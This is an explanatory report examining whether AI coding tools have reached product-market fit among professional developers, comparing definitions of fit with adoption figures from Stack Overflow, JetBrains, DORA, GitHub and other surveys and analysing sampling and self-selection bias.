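# Have generative AI tools reached product-market fit among professional software developers? What adoption surveys can and cannot show

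## What product-market fit means and what would count as evidence of it

Generative AI coding tools write, explain or change software code when a programmer asks in plain language or starts typing. Most people who write software for a living now use one. The commentator Philipp Dubach lists surveys that put the share between 90% and 93%. He also cites a trial with the tools of early 2025 in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Both findings bear on whether these tools have reached product-market fit, a term from start-up investing that means, roughly, that a product meets a demand strong enough for users to keep choosing it and paying for it. Wide use is part of that, but how large a part depends on what the term requires, and the people who coined and spread it defined it rather loosely.

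### The tools

Code completion came first. In June 2021 GitHub (2021), which hosts much of the world's code, released a preview of Copilot, a code editor add-on that suggests whole lines or functions as the developer types. Copilot went on general sale a year later, as Visual Studio Magazine reported in *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022).

Chatbots followed at the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released a free preview of ChatGPT, which answers questions in conversation. It builds on a model that can also generate code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new conversational AI system* (2022). Programmers were an obvious audience, and the first sample conversation in OpenAI's announcement (2022) opens with a user whose code does not work as expected.

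Coding agents, which carry out several steps themselves, became products in 2025. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview that February. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, it could search and edit a project's files, write and run tests, and submit the finished change. Google and OpenAI released rivals. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* describes coding as the use with the most immediate business value for agents. In *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, the consultancy Gartner now groups assistants, editors built around AI, agents that run in a text terminal, and larger agent platforms into one category.

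That breadth matters for any adoption figure. Adoption means the share of a stated group that uses a tool at or above a stated minimum frequency, so a developer who accepts a suggested line once a week and one who gives an agent an afternoon's work can both count as users.

### Where the term comes from

Marc Andreessen (2007), in *Product/Market Fit*, an essay for start-up founders, defined fit as "being in a good market with a product that can satisfy that market". He thought the market mattered more to a start-up's success or failure than its team or product, because a market with many real customers will take the first product that basically works, while even an excellent product fails if few people want it. He gave no way to measure fit, but wrote that founders can feel it when customers buy as fast as the company can produce, or usage grows as fast as it can add servers, and money piles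 up in the bank. When fit is missing, word of mouth stays weak, sales take too long and many deals never close.

Andreessen credited the thinking to Andy Rachleff, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Benchmark Capital. In the Pattern Breakers interview *Andy Rachleff on "How to Know If You've Got Product Market Fit"*, Rachleff says that Don Valentine of Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, invented the concept and that he only named it. Valentine wanted companies that could get everything else wrong and still succeed, because customers would pull the product out of their hands.

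Andreessen held that every successful start-up has reached product-market fit, and that fit is almost always the cause of the success. On that reading, the term is nearly a synonym for success, and nobody could tell in advance whether a product had it. Later writers proposed tests that a company can run before it succeeds.

### Tests of fit

The best-known test is a survey question. Sean Ellis, a marketer who had worked with Dropbox and other young companies, asked existing users how they would feel if they could no longer use the product. He considered a product to have fit if at least 40% answered "very disappointed". In his 2009 blog post *The Startup Pyramid*, he called this threshold "a bit arbitrary" but reported that, among nearly 100 start-ups he had compared, those that struggled to grow always scored below 40% and most of those that grew strongly scored above it.

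The question separates products that people need from those they only use. In an interview with Venture Hacks, a website for founders, Ellis gave the example of PayPal, which once let owners of handheld computers beam payments to each other. The service had plenty of returning users, but Ellis guessed that it was "more of a party trick" and that few would have minded losing it. People turned out to need web payments, which the company had not planned as its main business. Ellis also found that answers tend to vary with what people use a product for. Developers who build new websites might well answer quite differently about the same AI tool from those who maintain twenty-year-old banking software, and an average of their answers would not accurately describe either group.

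Ellis's test also leaves out everyone who tried the product and gave up. A tool would pass easily if nine in ten people abandoned it and the rest loved it. Ellis partly addressed this by adding that the satisfied users must represent a large enough market. For much the same reason, the consulting firm Kromatic says in *Product Market Fit Survey* that a score under 40% probably means the product lacks fit, but a higher score doesn't guarantee it.

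Retention is the share of users still active after a given period, so it accounts for people who have left. A company takes everyone who started in January, for example, and counts how many are still active in each later month. According to Sequoia Capital's *What Is Retention?*, a curve that keeps falling towards zero means that users aren't finding a reason to stay. A curve that drops and then levels off means that some users found lasting use, and a higher plateau indicates a healthier product. Alex Schultz, who worked on Facebook's growth, told would-be founders in *Lecture 6* that a curve which flattens shows fit "for some subset of market". A curve that flattens at 15%, for instance, shows that the product fits that 15% of users.

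The result then depends on what counts as "active", as Sequoia Capital's analysts stress. For a ride-hailing app, they would count completing a ride but not just opening the app. The problem is worse for code completion because it can run whenever the editor is open. Counting developers who had the feature switched on would give a far higher curve than counting developers who accepted a suggestion and kept it.

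None of these tests is a scientific measure. Rachleff favours growth through word of mouth and uses the net promoter score, which reflects how willing customers are to recommend a product, as a proxy. Yet he also relays a report that Facebook's score was minus 14 when the site was growing fastest. SKMurphy's *Product-Market Fit is a Fraction Not a Bit* (2010) treats fit as a matter of degree, for one set of customers at one point in time, which seems the most defensible reading. This reading also allows for a product to lose its fit. Sequoia Capital's analysts expect retention for most products to reach zero eventually, and cite the game Angry Birds, which fell from tens of millions of monthly users to a few hundred thousand.

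### Which product, and whose demand

All of these rules developed around single products from single companies. There is no agreed threshold for a whole class of products, and applying the rules to a class takes some care.

When a developer drops Copilot for Claude Code, GitHub loses a user, but demand for AI coding tools does not shrink. Lasting demand for the class, whichever product developers choose, can be called category fit, and it can be strong even while every individual product struggles to keep its customers. Andreessen similarly expected a good market to be satisfied by whichever workable product arrived first. *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes a brief window for products built on AI models, in which a new model either wins a loyal group of users or loses them, and which may close with the next big launch.

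Ellis's question can mislead about the fit of a whole category. A developer with three good substitutes might not mind losing one tool but be very disappointed to lose them all, so each product could score low even if the category had high fit. Retention data have a similar problem because a supplier sees only its own customers. Measuring retention across the category would require following the same developers from tool to tool.

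Developers use these tools, but their employers often pay for them, and the two can disagree. A company may buy licences that sit idle, or refuse to pay for a tool its programmers love. Rachleff has separate tests for consumers and for companies. One test for companies is to end the free trial after 30 days, whatever happens. "If the customer doesn't scream", he says, there is no fit. Another is to divide what a sales team's deals contribute, after the direct costs of supplying the customer, by what the team costs. A ratio above one indicates fit. Rachleff also warns that founders fool themselves with growth they have bought. Usage that an employer requires seems to deserve the same suspicion, because the developers did not choose the tool.

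The older definitions of product-market fit are least helpful on cost. Andreessen asked readers to assume that a company could make money at scale, with each customer bringing in at least as much as it cost to win them. That assumption needs checking for AI tools, because every request uses computing power that costs money. Gartner reports that suppliers are moving from a fixed price per user to usage-based charges for this reason. Strong demand at a price below cost is real demand, but it does not show that the product can survive at a price that covers its costs.

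A workable definition is that AI coding tools have product-market fit if they meet a strong demand. Evidence of that demand would be users who keep using the tools, would miss them if they were gone, and pay enough, themselves or through their employers, to sustain the supply.

### A ladder of claims

"Developers have adopted AI" can refer to at least seven different claims, each requiring more evidence than the one before. The table lists each claim, the kind of evidence that would confirm it, and the result for an invented team of ten developers.

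| Claim about the developer | Evidence that would support it | The invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the tool | A survey question | 10 of 10 |
| Has tried it | A survey question or account records | 10 of 10 |
| Uses it regularly | A survey question with a stated frequency, or usage logs | 9 of 10 |
| Would miss it | Ellis's question, or taking the tool away | 5 of the 9 users |
| Pays what it costs to supply, directly or through an employer | Prices set against the supplier's costs | No: $200 a month paid, $300 spent |
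| Produces more with it | Recorded output, compared with similar work done without the tool | No: 40 tasks a month before and after |
| Is better off years later | Benefits that remain after the costs of review, repair, maintenance and the tool | No: 36 tasks a month after two years |

Nine of the team's ten developers use an AI tool every week, and five of those nine, or 56%, would be very disappointed to lose it, which is well above Ellis's threshold. Their employer pays $200 a month for ten licences, at $20 each. The supplier spends $300 a month on computing to serve the team and covers the $100 difference with investors' money. Each user saves four hours a week on writing code, or 36 hours across the team. But the team spends an extra 36 hours a week reviewing the additional code and repairing faults, so it finishes the same number of tasks as before. Two years later, it has a larger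 body of code that its members understand less well, and it finishes 36 tasks a month, down from 40.

A survey of this team would find 90% adoption, and all nine users could say truthfully that they write code faster. These numbers were chosen so that the early claims hold and the later ones fail, but the reverse can also happen. If only three people on a team used the tool, but each cleared a backlog that no one had managed to clear for years, adoption would be 30% and the gain would be large. So the ladder orders the claims by how hard they are to establish, and a team can meet a later one without meeting an earlier one.

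As defined above, a tool has product-market fit if users use it regularly and would miss it, and if payments cover its cost. Fit does not require higher output, since a developer might reasonably want a tool that removes tedium even if it doesn't shorten the working day. But an employer presumably buys the tool hoping for more or better software, and if that never arrives, it has a reason to stop paying even if developers like the tool. Measured productivity therefore affects fit mainly through the employer's decision to keep paying, and with a delay, because an employer may take years to find out whether the tool has helped.

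### Survey terms

The claims near the top of the table usually come from surveys, which differ in how they select respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, as when researchers draw names at random from a complete list of employees. An opt-in survey includes anyone who sees it and chooses to respond. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024), a briefing for a US government agency, identifies that choice as the main worry, because people who volunteer may differ from those who do not. For instance, a developer who enjoys AI tools may be more likely to click on a questionnaire about them.

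The margin of error is how far a survey's result may be from the true figure because it asked a sample instead of everyone. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the example of a governor approved of by 58% of a sample. If the margin is three percentage points, the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. Pollsters usually set the range so that it would capture the true figure 95 times in 100. The margin doesn't include errors from other sources, such as a badly worded question, and it applies only to probability samples. The pollster Gary Langer, in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), quotes AAPOR's view that reporting a margin of error for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

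Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known features of the population. If developers under 30 make up a fifth of the respondents but two-fifths of all developers, each of their answers counts double and each older developer's counts as three-quarters. This can correct a sample's age or country mix if there are reliable figures for the whole population. No census measures developers' enthusiasm for AI, so a survey can match the profession on age and country and still include too many enthusiasts.

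## Adoption surveys of developers and their figures

The best-known figures on how many developers use AI come from a few regular surveys. The companies and publishers that run them ask different people about different tools and define "user" differently, so although several headline figures are close to 90%, they don't measure the same thing.

### The main surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its annual survey since 2023. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2025 survey drew over 49,000 responses from 177 countries, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), although only 33,662 people answered the question about AI use. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025)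 reports that 47% of those people used AI tools daily, as did 51% of the 26,004 professional developers among them.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a training company's summary of the results, reports that about 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work. Among those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

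That 73% leaves out everyone who doesn't use an assistant or agent, so it can't be compared directly with the 47% for 2025. Even if all 83% used one, daily users would make up only 61% of respondents. Stack Overflow also states that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but the chart behind that claim appears to cover only people who already use AI every day. Of these, 26% spend one to two hours on it, 24% two to four hours, and 31% four hours or more.

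JetBrains, which sells code editors and AI tools, published two surveys of professional developers in 2026. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports that 90% of the more than 10,000 developers surveyed in January regularly used at least one AI tool at work for coding and related tasks. The figure was 74% for specialised tools such as assistants, AI-based editors and agents, which excludes people who used only a general chatbot. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, of more than 15,000 developers surveyed between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

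DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how organisations build and release software, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, reported 90% adoption and median use of two hours a day. This still seems to be DORA's latest figure, since its lead, Nathen Harvey, presented the 2025 research in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk published in October 2026 by InfoQ, a software news site.

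The highest figure comes from the smallest of the annual surveys. The Pragmatic Engineer (2026), a newsletter for software engineers, asked its readers which AI tools they used and which had "stuck around", and offered a detailed report in return. More than 900 subscribers answered, and 95% of them used AI tools at least weekly, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), a repost of the newsletter's article.

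SlashData (2026), a firm that surveys developers, found that 88% of professional developers worked with AI in some way in the first quarter of 2026, and that 79% used AI-assisted tools. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of the 1,100 respondents to a short survey in April 2026 used AI agents at work.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
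| Stack Overflow, 2023 and 2024 | Anyone who chose to answer | Currently uses AI tools in development | 44%, then 62% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 33,662, of whom 26,004 professionals | The same, with a choice of frequencies | 79% at any frequency, 47% daily (professionals: 81% and 51%) |
| DORA, 2025 | Nearly 5,000 technology professionals | AI adoption, with no minimum frequency in the headline | 90% |
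| JetBrains, January 2026 | Over 10,000 professional developers | Regular use of an AI tool at work | 90% any tool, 74% a specialised one |
| The Pragmatic Engineer, early 2026 | Over 900 newsletter subscribers | Uses AI tools at least weekly | 95% |
| SlashData, January–March 2026 | Professional developers | Works with AI models, tools, APIs or services | 88%, including 79% using AI-assisted tools |
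| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | 1,100 developers and other professionals | Uses AI agents at work | 59% at any frequency, 37% daily |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Over 15,000 professional developers | Uses coding agents at work | 90% at least weekly, 68% daily |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 30,903 | Uses at least one kind of AI tool at work | 83% |

### What counts as use

Answers to a single survey question can produce very different adoption figures. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" Counting only daily users gives 47%. Adding weekly users raises the figure to 65%, and adding those who used the tools monthly or less raises it to 79%. Stack Overflow's headline figure was 84% because it also included people who did not use AI tools but planned to start soon.

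The 83% for 2026 is better compared with 79% for 2025 than with that 84%, which would make adoption appear to have stalled. Even this comparison is rough, because Stack Overflow changed the question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which recalculates the series from the individual answers, explains that in 2026 Stack Overflow asked about use "in your role at work" and had respondents tick the kinds of tools they used. Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so for 2026 Our World in Data counts those who create code as a primary part of their job. Any of these differences could explain a small change between 2025 and 2026, but they can hardly explain the rise from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, when the basic question stayed the same.

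"Using AI tools" can also mean using them for something other than writing code. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked respondents, task by task, whether they already used AI mostly or partly, planned to, or had no plans to. It published each percentage as a share of the people who gave that answer for at least one task, which makes the results easy to misread. Converting the percentages back into numbers of people gives roughly 14,300 already using AI to write code, or 47% of the 30,500 who answered for that task. In the same survey, 79% used AI tools. The equivalent figure for using AI to search for answers was about 59% of those who answered for that task.

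IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* describes Ananya Kapoor, a software engineer at the financial services company Stripe, who uses Claude Code every day. Some mornings she uses it to investigate an error, and she values its help in understanding how parts of a large program interact. She would count as a daily user in any of these surveys, even on a day when she accepted no code from it.

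DORA's *Survey Questions* cover a similar range of uses. DORA asked how often people had used AI at work in the last three months in each of four modes: predictive text such as code completion, chat, making broad code changes with the AI, and agents working in the background. The headline figure of 90% does not distinguish between these modes.

Survey figures differ most on agents. In April 2026, half of Stack Overflow's respondents used agents at least weekly (37% daily, 13% weekly). A few weeks later, JetBrains put weekly use at 90%. The executives, students and researchers in Stack Overflow's sample explain little of the gap, because weekly use was only 51% even among its full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the behind-the-scenes parts of an application.

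The definition of an agent probably explains more of the 40-point difference. In 2025 Stack Overflow defined agents as software that works "with minimal to no direct human intervention", and the April survey offered a separate answer for people whose AI tools were not autonomous. JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another", whether they ran locally or remotely. A developer who lets Claude Code edit files but approves every change might well answer no to Stack Overflow and yes to JetBrains. The two surveys also reached different people, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference comes from the definition.

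JetBrains' 90% figure for January covers regular use of any AI tool, while its 90% figure for mid-2026 covers weekly use of agents alone. If agents are one kind of specialised tool, the share of developers using specialised tools must have risen from 74% to at least 90% in about five months. That is possible, since the share using Claude Code at work more than doubled over the same period. Some developers may also have become agent users without choosing a new tool, since GitHub Copilot, which began as code completion, now appears in Stack Overflow's list of coding agents.

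The surveys also define "developer" differently. About 90% of JetBrains' respondents were programmers or software engineers, and the rest included data scientists and testers who write code. According to Crouse's *Google DORA Research* (2025), DORA's respondents included product managers, quality assurance staff and security professionals. Stack Overflow's totals for all respondents include people still learning to code. People who opt in to a survey also may not represent developers as a whole. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its sample of 7,258 web developers.

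### Differences between groups of developers

The best figures on seniority come from Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which less experienced developers used AI tools somewhat more. Among developers with one to five years of work experience, 85% used the tools and 56% used them daily, compared with 78% and 47% of those with more than ten years.

People learning to code used AI less than any of the working groups. In 2025, 73% of them used it, up from 63% a year earlier, and 40% used it daily. So AI use isn't simply higher among younger or newer programmers. Working developers may have more routine code to write, or employers who encourage the tools, and some learners may avoid AI to practise the skill themselves. Stack Overflow's figures don't separate these explanations.

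The ranking looks different for agents in Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, where 52% of software architects (who design the overall structure of systems) and 50% of senior executives reported daily use, compared with 40% of full-stack developers. These figures may come from very few people. The architects' answers were 52%, 26%, 4%, 4%, 11% and 4%, which exactly match a group of 27 people split 14, 7, 1, 1, 3 and 1. A multiple of 27 would also fit, but the group cannot have been large in a survey of 1,100 people. The result is therefore weak evidence that senior staff have overtaken programmers.

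The same caution applies to the differences by industry. Daily use of agents ranged from 17% in energy to 55% in financial technology. It was 44% in software development, 35% in government, and 31% in banking and financial services. Older systems and stricter rules at banks might explain the gap between banking and financial technology, but with groups this small, it could also be due to chance.

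Figures by country and company size mostly concern single products. In mid-2026, 47% of developers in the United States used Claude Code at work, against 39% worldwide, according to JetBrains. Developers in India were more than twice as likely as developers worldwide to use Google's Antigravity. JetBrains also found that in January, 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used GitHub Copilot at work, against 29% of developers worldwide. The choice of tool therefore varies by country and company size, but these figures do not establish whether developers in the United States or at large companies use AI tools overall more than others do.

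The mix of company sizes among respondents can also change from year to year. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who worked alone rose from 3.9% in 2025 to 10.5% in 2026. Stack Overflow suggests that agents are making it easier for developers to go into business alone, but more people who work alone may also have happened to answer. If they use AI more than employees do, the overall share of respondents using AI would rise even if nobody had changed their habits.

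### People who do not use the tools

In 2025, 16% of Stack Overflow's survey respondents did not use AI tools and had no plans to, and another 5% did not use them but planned to start. Among professional developers, the figures were 15% and just under 5%. The share who neither used AI nor planned to rose slightly with experience, from 12% of those in their first five years to 17% of those with more than ten.

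By April 2026, 21% of respondents to Stack Overflow's short survey used no AI at all. About 21% used no AI tools in the 2025 survey, which suggests little change. The larger 2026 survey implies that 17% used no AI. Stack Overflow's chart shows 14% for 2025, but its two 2025 labels seem to be swapped. In the full 2025 results, that 14% used AI only for suggestions and completion. Another 38% had no plans to use agents, but many of them may have used other AI tools.

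It is harder to establish why people don't use these tools. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked 28,930 respondents about possible drawbacks of agents. About 87% were concerned about accuracy and 81% about the security and privacy of data. Just over half saw cost as a barrier, and 43% agreed that learning to use agents well takes significant time and effort. But the figures combine users and non-users, so these concerns are not necessarily reasons for avoiding agents. That year 31% of respondents used agents. If 87% worried about accuracy, then at least 18% of respondents used agents despite that worry, which is more than half of all agent users.

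Employers' rules are a more direct obstacle. In the same survey, 28% agreed that their company's IT or security staff had strict rules that did not allow them to use agents. Because these developers may still want to use agents, a judgement about product-market fit should distinguish them from developers who tried an agent and disliked it.

Some of the concerns had weakened by April 2026. The share strongly agreeing that they worried about accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, and for security it fell from 56% to 44%. Cost was a barrier for 38%, down from 53%. Better tools may have eased people's concerns, or more of the respondents may simply have been users by then, since daily users tend to worry less. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), based on a February survey of almost 900 people, reports that lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of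 weekly users but only 38% of daily users. This could be because people with doubts use the tools less or because frequent use reduces their doubts.

Many users also keep AI out of part of their work. Stack Overflow reported in 2025 that 76% of developers did not plan to use it for deployment and monitoring. It calculated this share in an unusual way, and among everyone who answered about each task, the figure is nearer 65% for deployment and monitoring and about 24% for writing code. In 2026, according to Stack Overflow, 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in familiar areas, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Mistakes in live systems can reach customers at once, while those in a draft are usually easy to fix before release.

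Some people use the tools without liking them much. In 2026, 62% of the 14,428 people who answered Stack Overflow's question had a favourable attitude to using AI at work, rising to 71% among daily users. Since 83% used AI, at least a fifth of respondents must be using it without a favourable view, assuming that the people who answered the two questions were broadly alike. Disapproval has not fallen as use has grown, with 20% unfavourable in 2025 and 22% in 2026. Some of these users presumably work for employers who expect them to use AI. Others may find the tools useful but dislike what they do to the job. People in either group might not say they would be "very disappointed" to lose the tools, which is the answer Sean Ellis used to test for fit.

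### Where the surveys agree

Although these surveys differ, they leave little doubt that most of the developers who answer them use AI. In surveys from 2025 onwards, between 79% and 90% of respondents use some AI tool, except in the survey of newsletter readers, where 95% use one weekly.

The organisations that have repeated their questions also found growth. In SlashData's surveys, the share of professional developers who did not work with AI at all fell from 28% in early 2024 to 24% a year later, and then to 12%. DORA reported a rise in adoption between 2024 and 2025, and the share of Stack Overflow respondents using agents rose from 31% to 59% in under a year. The levels depend heavily on definitions, but changes in wording and respondents are unlikely to explain why all three surveys show growth.

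The surveys' figures are closer on how often people use the tools once they have them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 63% of professional developers who used AI at all did so daily. A year later, 73% of those using coding assistants or agents used them daily. In JetBrains' figures for mid-2026, 68% of developers used agents daily and 90% at least weekly, which implies that 76% of those weekly users used them daily. Far fewer people used agents in the April survey, but 63% of those who did still used them every day.

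## Sample size, self-selection and whether the surveys represent developers

The respondents to these surveys chose to take part, and a larger sample does nothing to correct for that. Self-selection is therefore a better objection to the figures than the common one about sample size. A few hundred or a few thousand people can represent tens of millions of developers if they are chosen at random.

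### Why a small sample can be enough

For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the margin of error of a percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving a certain answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The factor of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95 times in 100.

In a survey that GitHub published in 2023, 92% of 500 respondents used AI tools. If GitHub had drawn those 500 people at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 2.4 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between about 90% and 94%.

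The size of the population does not appear in the formula. A fuller version multiplies the result by √(1 − n/N), where N is the population size, but this makes no visible difference for 500 people out of 30 million. Even for 500 out of 5,000, it only reduces the margin from 2.4 points to 2.3. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for any size of pot if the cook has stirred it well.

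### How many developers there are

The total number of developers matters more when a survey's sample is not random, and estimates of it vary widely. SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) counts 36.5 million of those developers as professionals. JetBrains' *Data Playground* estimates that there were 20.8 million professionals in the same year. Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* estimates 27 million developers of all kinds.

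Much of the difference comes from who counts as a developer. SlashData includes anyone involved in a software project "in any capacity", even people who build applications with visual tools and write little code. JetBrains (2024) counts only employed people and leaves out students and hobbyists.

SlashData and JetBrains also use different methods to estimate the number of developers. SlashData combines its own survey with counts of GitHub and Stack Overflow accounts and with American and European employment statistics. JetBrains takes the number of programmers per head from each country's labour statistics and multiplies it by the country's population. For countries without figures, it uses a value near the bottom of the range for their region. In tests on past data, the JetBrains model was off by 14% on average. Changing the method can alter the estimate by more than that. JetBrains estimated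 13.4 million developers for 2023 under an older method (JetBrains, 2025) and now estimates 18.2 million for the same year.

The calculations below assume 30 million developers, a round number between these estimates.

### When respondents choose themselves

Meng showed that the error in any sample average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people differ in the trait, and for a yes-or-no trait it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the true share. ρ is the correlation across the whole population between having the trait and answering the survey. If users and non-users are equally likely to answer, ρ is zero and so is the error. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

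Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had 30,903 responses, or about 0.1% of 30 million developers. The middle term is then 31.1. If 80% of developers really use AI, σ is 0.4. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.1 × 0.4, or about 6 percentage points, so the survey would report 86%. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.4 points.

Meng also converts such an error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would typically be just as far off. This is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², or 41 people here.

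So few people answered that the correlation between using AI and answering the survey would be only 0.016 even if every respondent used AI. A correlation of 0.005 means that about 11 in every 10,000 AI users answered, against 7 in every 10,000 non-users. Users were therefore 1.6 times as likely to answer, which is a moderate bias.

The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's study of the 2016 US presidential election, which compared a large online survey with the actual vote. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in the survey was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for AI use among developers, and researchers can't calculate it from the sample because everyone in the sample answered.

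Meng emphasises that, for a given correlation, the error grows with the population. The error would be nearly 8 points with SlashData's figure of 47.2 million developers, and about 5 with JetBrains' figure of 20.8 million. But the correlation may not stay the same as the population changes. If users are 1.6 times as likely to answer as non-users, a true adoption rate of 80% appears as 86% whatever the population. For developer surveys, that ratio is easier to argue about than a correlation, because one can ask who would see the invitation and who would bother to reply.

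The number of respondents doesn't change this bias either. A survey of 500 people with the same ratio would also tend to report 86%, but its three-point margin of error would at least indicate some uncertainty. A larger survey has a smaller margin of error, which, as Meng warns, makes people more confident in the same biased estimate.

### A test against vaccination records

The best-known test of this problem is *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021), which compared survey estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine with government counts of the doses given.

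In 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid-19 vaccination, and a US Census Bureau survey collected about 75,000 per round. By May, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. A panel run by the polling firm Ipsos for the news site Axios had only about 1,000 responses a week, but it sampled more carefully and came close to the official figure.

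Unlike most developer surveys, the two large vaccination surveys chose at random whom to invite. But few of the people invited replied, and vaccinated people were more willing to. The Census Bureau also weighted its answers by education and race, among other things, and its estimate was still off by 14 points. Stack Overflow and JetBrains rely on whoever notices a message or an advert, and there is no official count of AI users to check their results against.

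### GitHub's 92%

A survey's margin of error can reveal little about its quality, as GitHub's 2023 survey shows. Shani (2023), then GitHub's chief product officer, reported in *Survey reveals AI's impact on the developer experience* that 92% of developers were using AI coding tools. Wakefield Research, a polling firm, had surveyed 500 developers online that March. All worked in the United States at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and none were students or managers, so even a perfect sample would have represented only staff at large American employers. Shani did not explain how Wakefield found them and referred readers to GitHub's press office for the full methodology.

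It isn't clear what the 92% measures. Shani describes it in one place as the share who used the tools "either at work or in their personal time", and in another as the share who used them at work. She also reports that 6% used the tools only outside work, so on the first description 86% used them at work. Fortune (2023) reported that 92% used them "at work and for outside projects", but Shani reports that 67% did both.

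Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, asked GitHub for more detail. He reported in *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools?* that all the respondents worked full-time and only 6% were younger than 29. The 6% seems low, even for large companies. Younger developers use AI somewhat more in Stack Overflow's data, so a shortage of them would, if anything, make the 92% too low.

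Orosz objected mainly that GitHub had not released the full results, and he suspected it of picking those that suited its story. For example, GitHub wrote that developers wanted collaboration to be a top measure of their performance. In the figures Orosz could compare, 35% wanted managers to measure it and 33% said managers already did. He still accepted the 92% as a sign that the tools had spread well beyond the people he knew.

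Stack Overflow's survey of the same year put use at 44%. The 48-point gap is too large to be sampling error, since one survey had 500 respondents and the other had tens of thousands. GitHub surveyed a narrower population and counted personal use, which probably explains some of the gap. GitHub also sells Copilot, so it had a reason to prefer a high number. That is grounds for wanting the full results, but not evidence that the answers were wrong.

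A year later GitHub surveyed 2,000 people, 500 each in the United States, Brazil, India and Germany. *Survey* (Daigle, 2024) described the 2023 sample as small and reported that more than 97% of the new respondents had used AI coding tools at work "at some point". The larger sample reduced the nominal margin of error to less than one point, but the 97% included anyone who had used a tool at work even once, because GitHub had deliberately not asked how often. Between 99% and 100% of respondents also expected AI to improve the security of code. Developers rarely agree so closely, so either the sample was unusually keen on AI or the question made disagreement difficult.

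### Stack Overflow's shrinking sample

Stack Overflow mostly finds its survey respondents among its own users. In 2025 it recruited mainly through messages on its site, blog posts, emails, banner adverts and social media, and it acknowledges that its most engaged users were more likely to notice the invitations (Stack Overflow, 2025). Adverts on Reddit brought in under 2% of responses. Of those who answered, 76% had used the site for at least six years (Stack Overflow, 2025).

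The number of responses fell by 37%, from 49,009 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. In a random sample this would hardly matter, because the margin of error on an 80% result would rise only from 0.35 to 0.45 percentage points. But the drop could skew the results if the people who stopped answering differ from those who stayed.

Developers who take their questions to a chatbot may visit Stack Overflow less and so be less likely to see its survey. In *2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey Results* (2025), an online discussion, one commenter guessed that "pro-AI devs have abandoned the site", while opponents of AI were upset about the site's dealings with AI companies. If pro-AI developers have left, that would make the survey understate AI use. For example, if 90% of developers used AI, and those who did were half as likely to answer as those who didn't, the survey would show 82%, close to the 83% it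 reported for 2026.

But AI use also brings people to Stack Overflow. In Stack Overflow (2025), 35% of respondents reported visiting the site after running into problems with AI answers. This would make the survey more likely to reach AI users, though perhaps the more frustrated ones.

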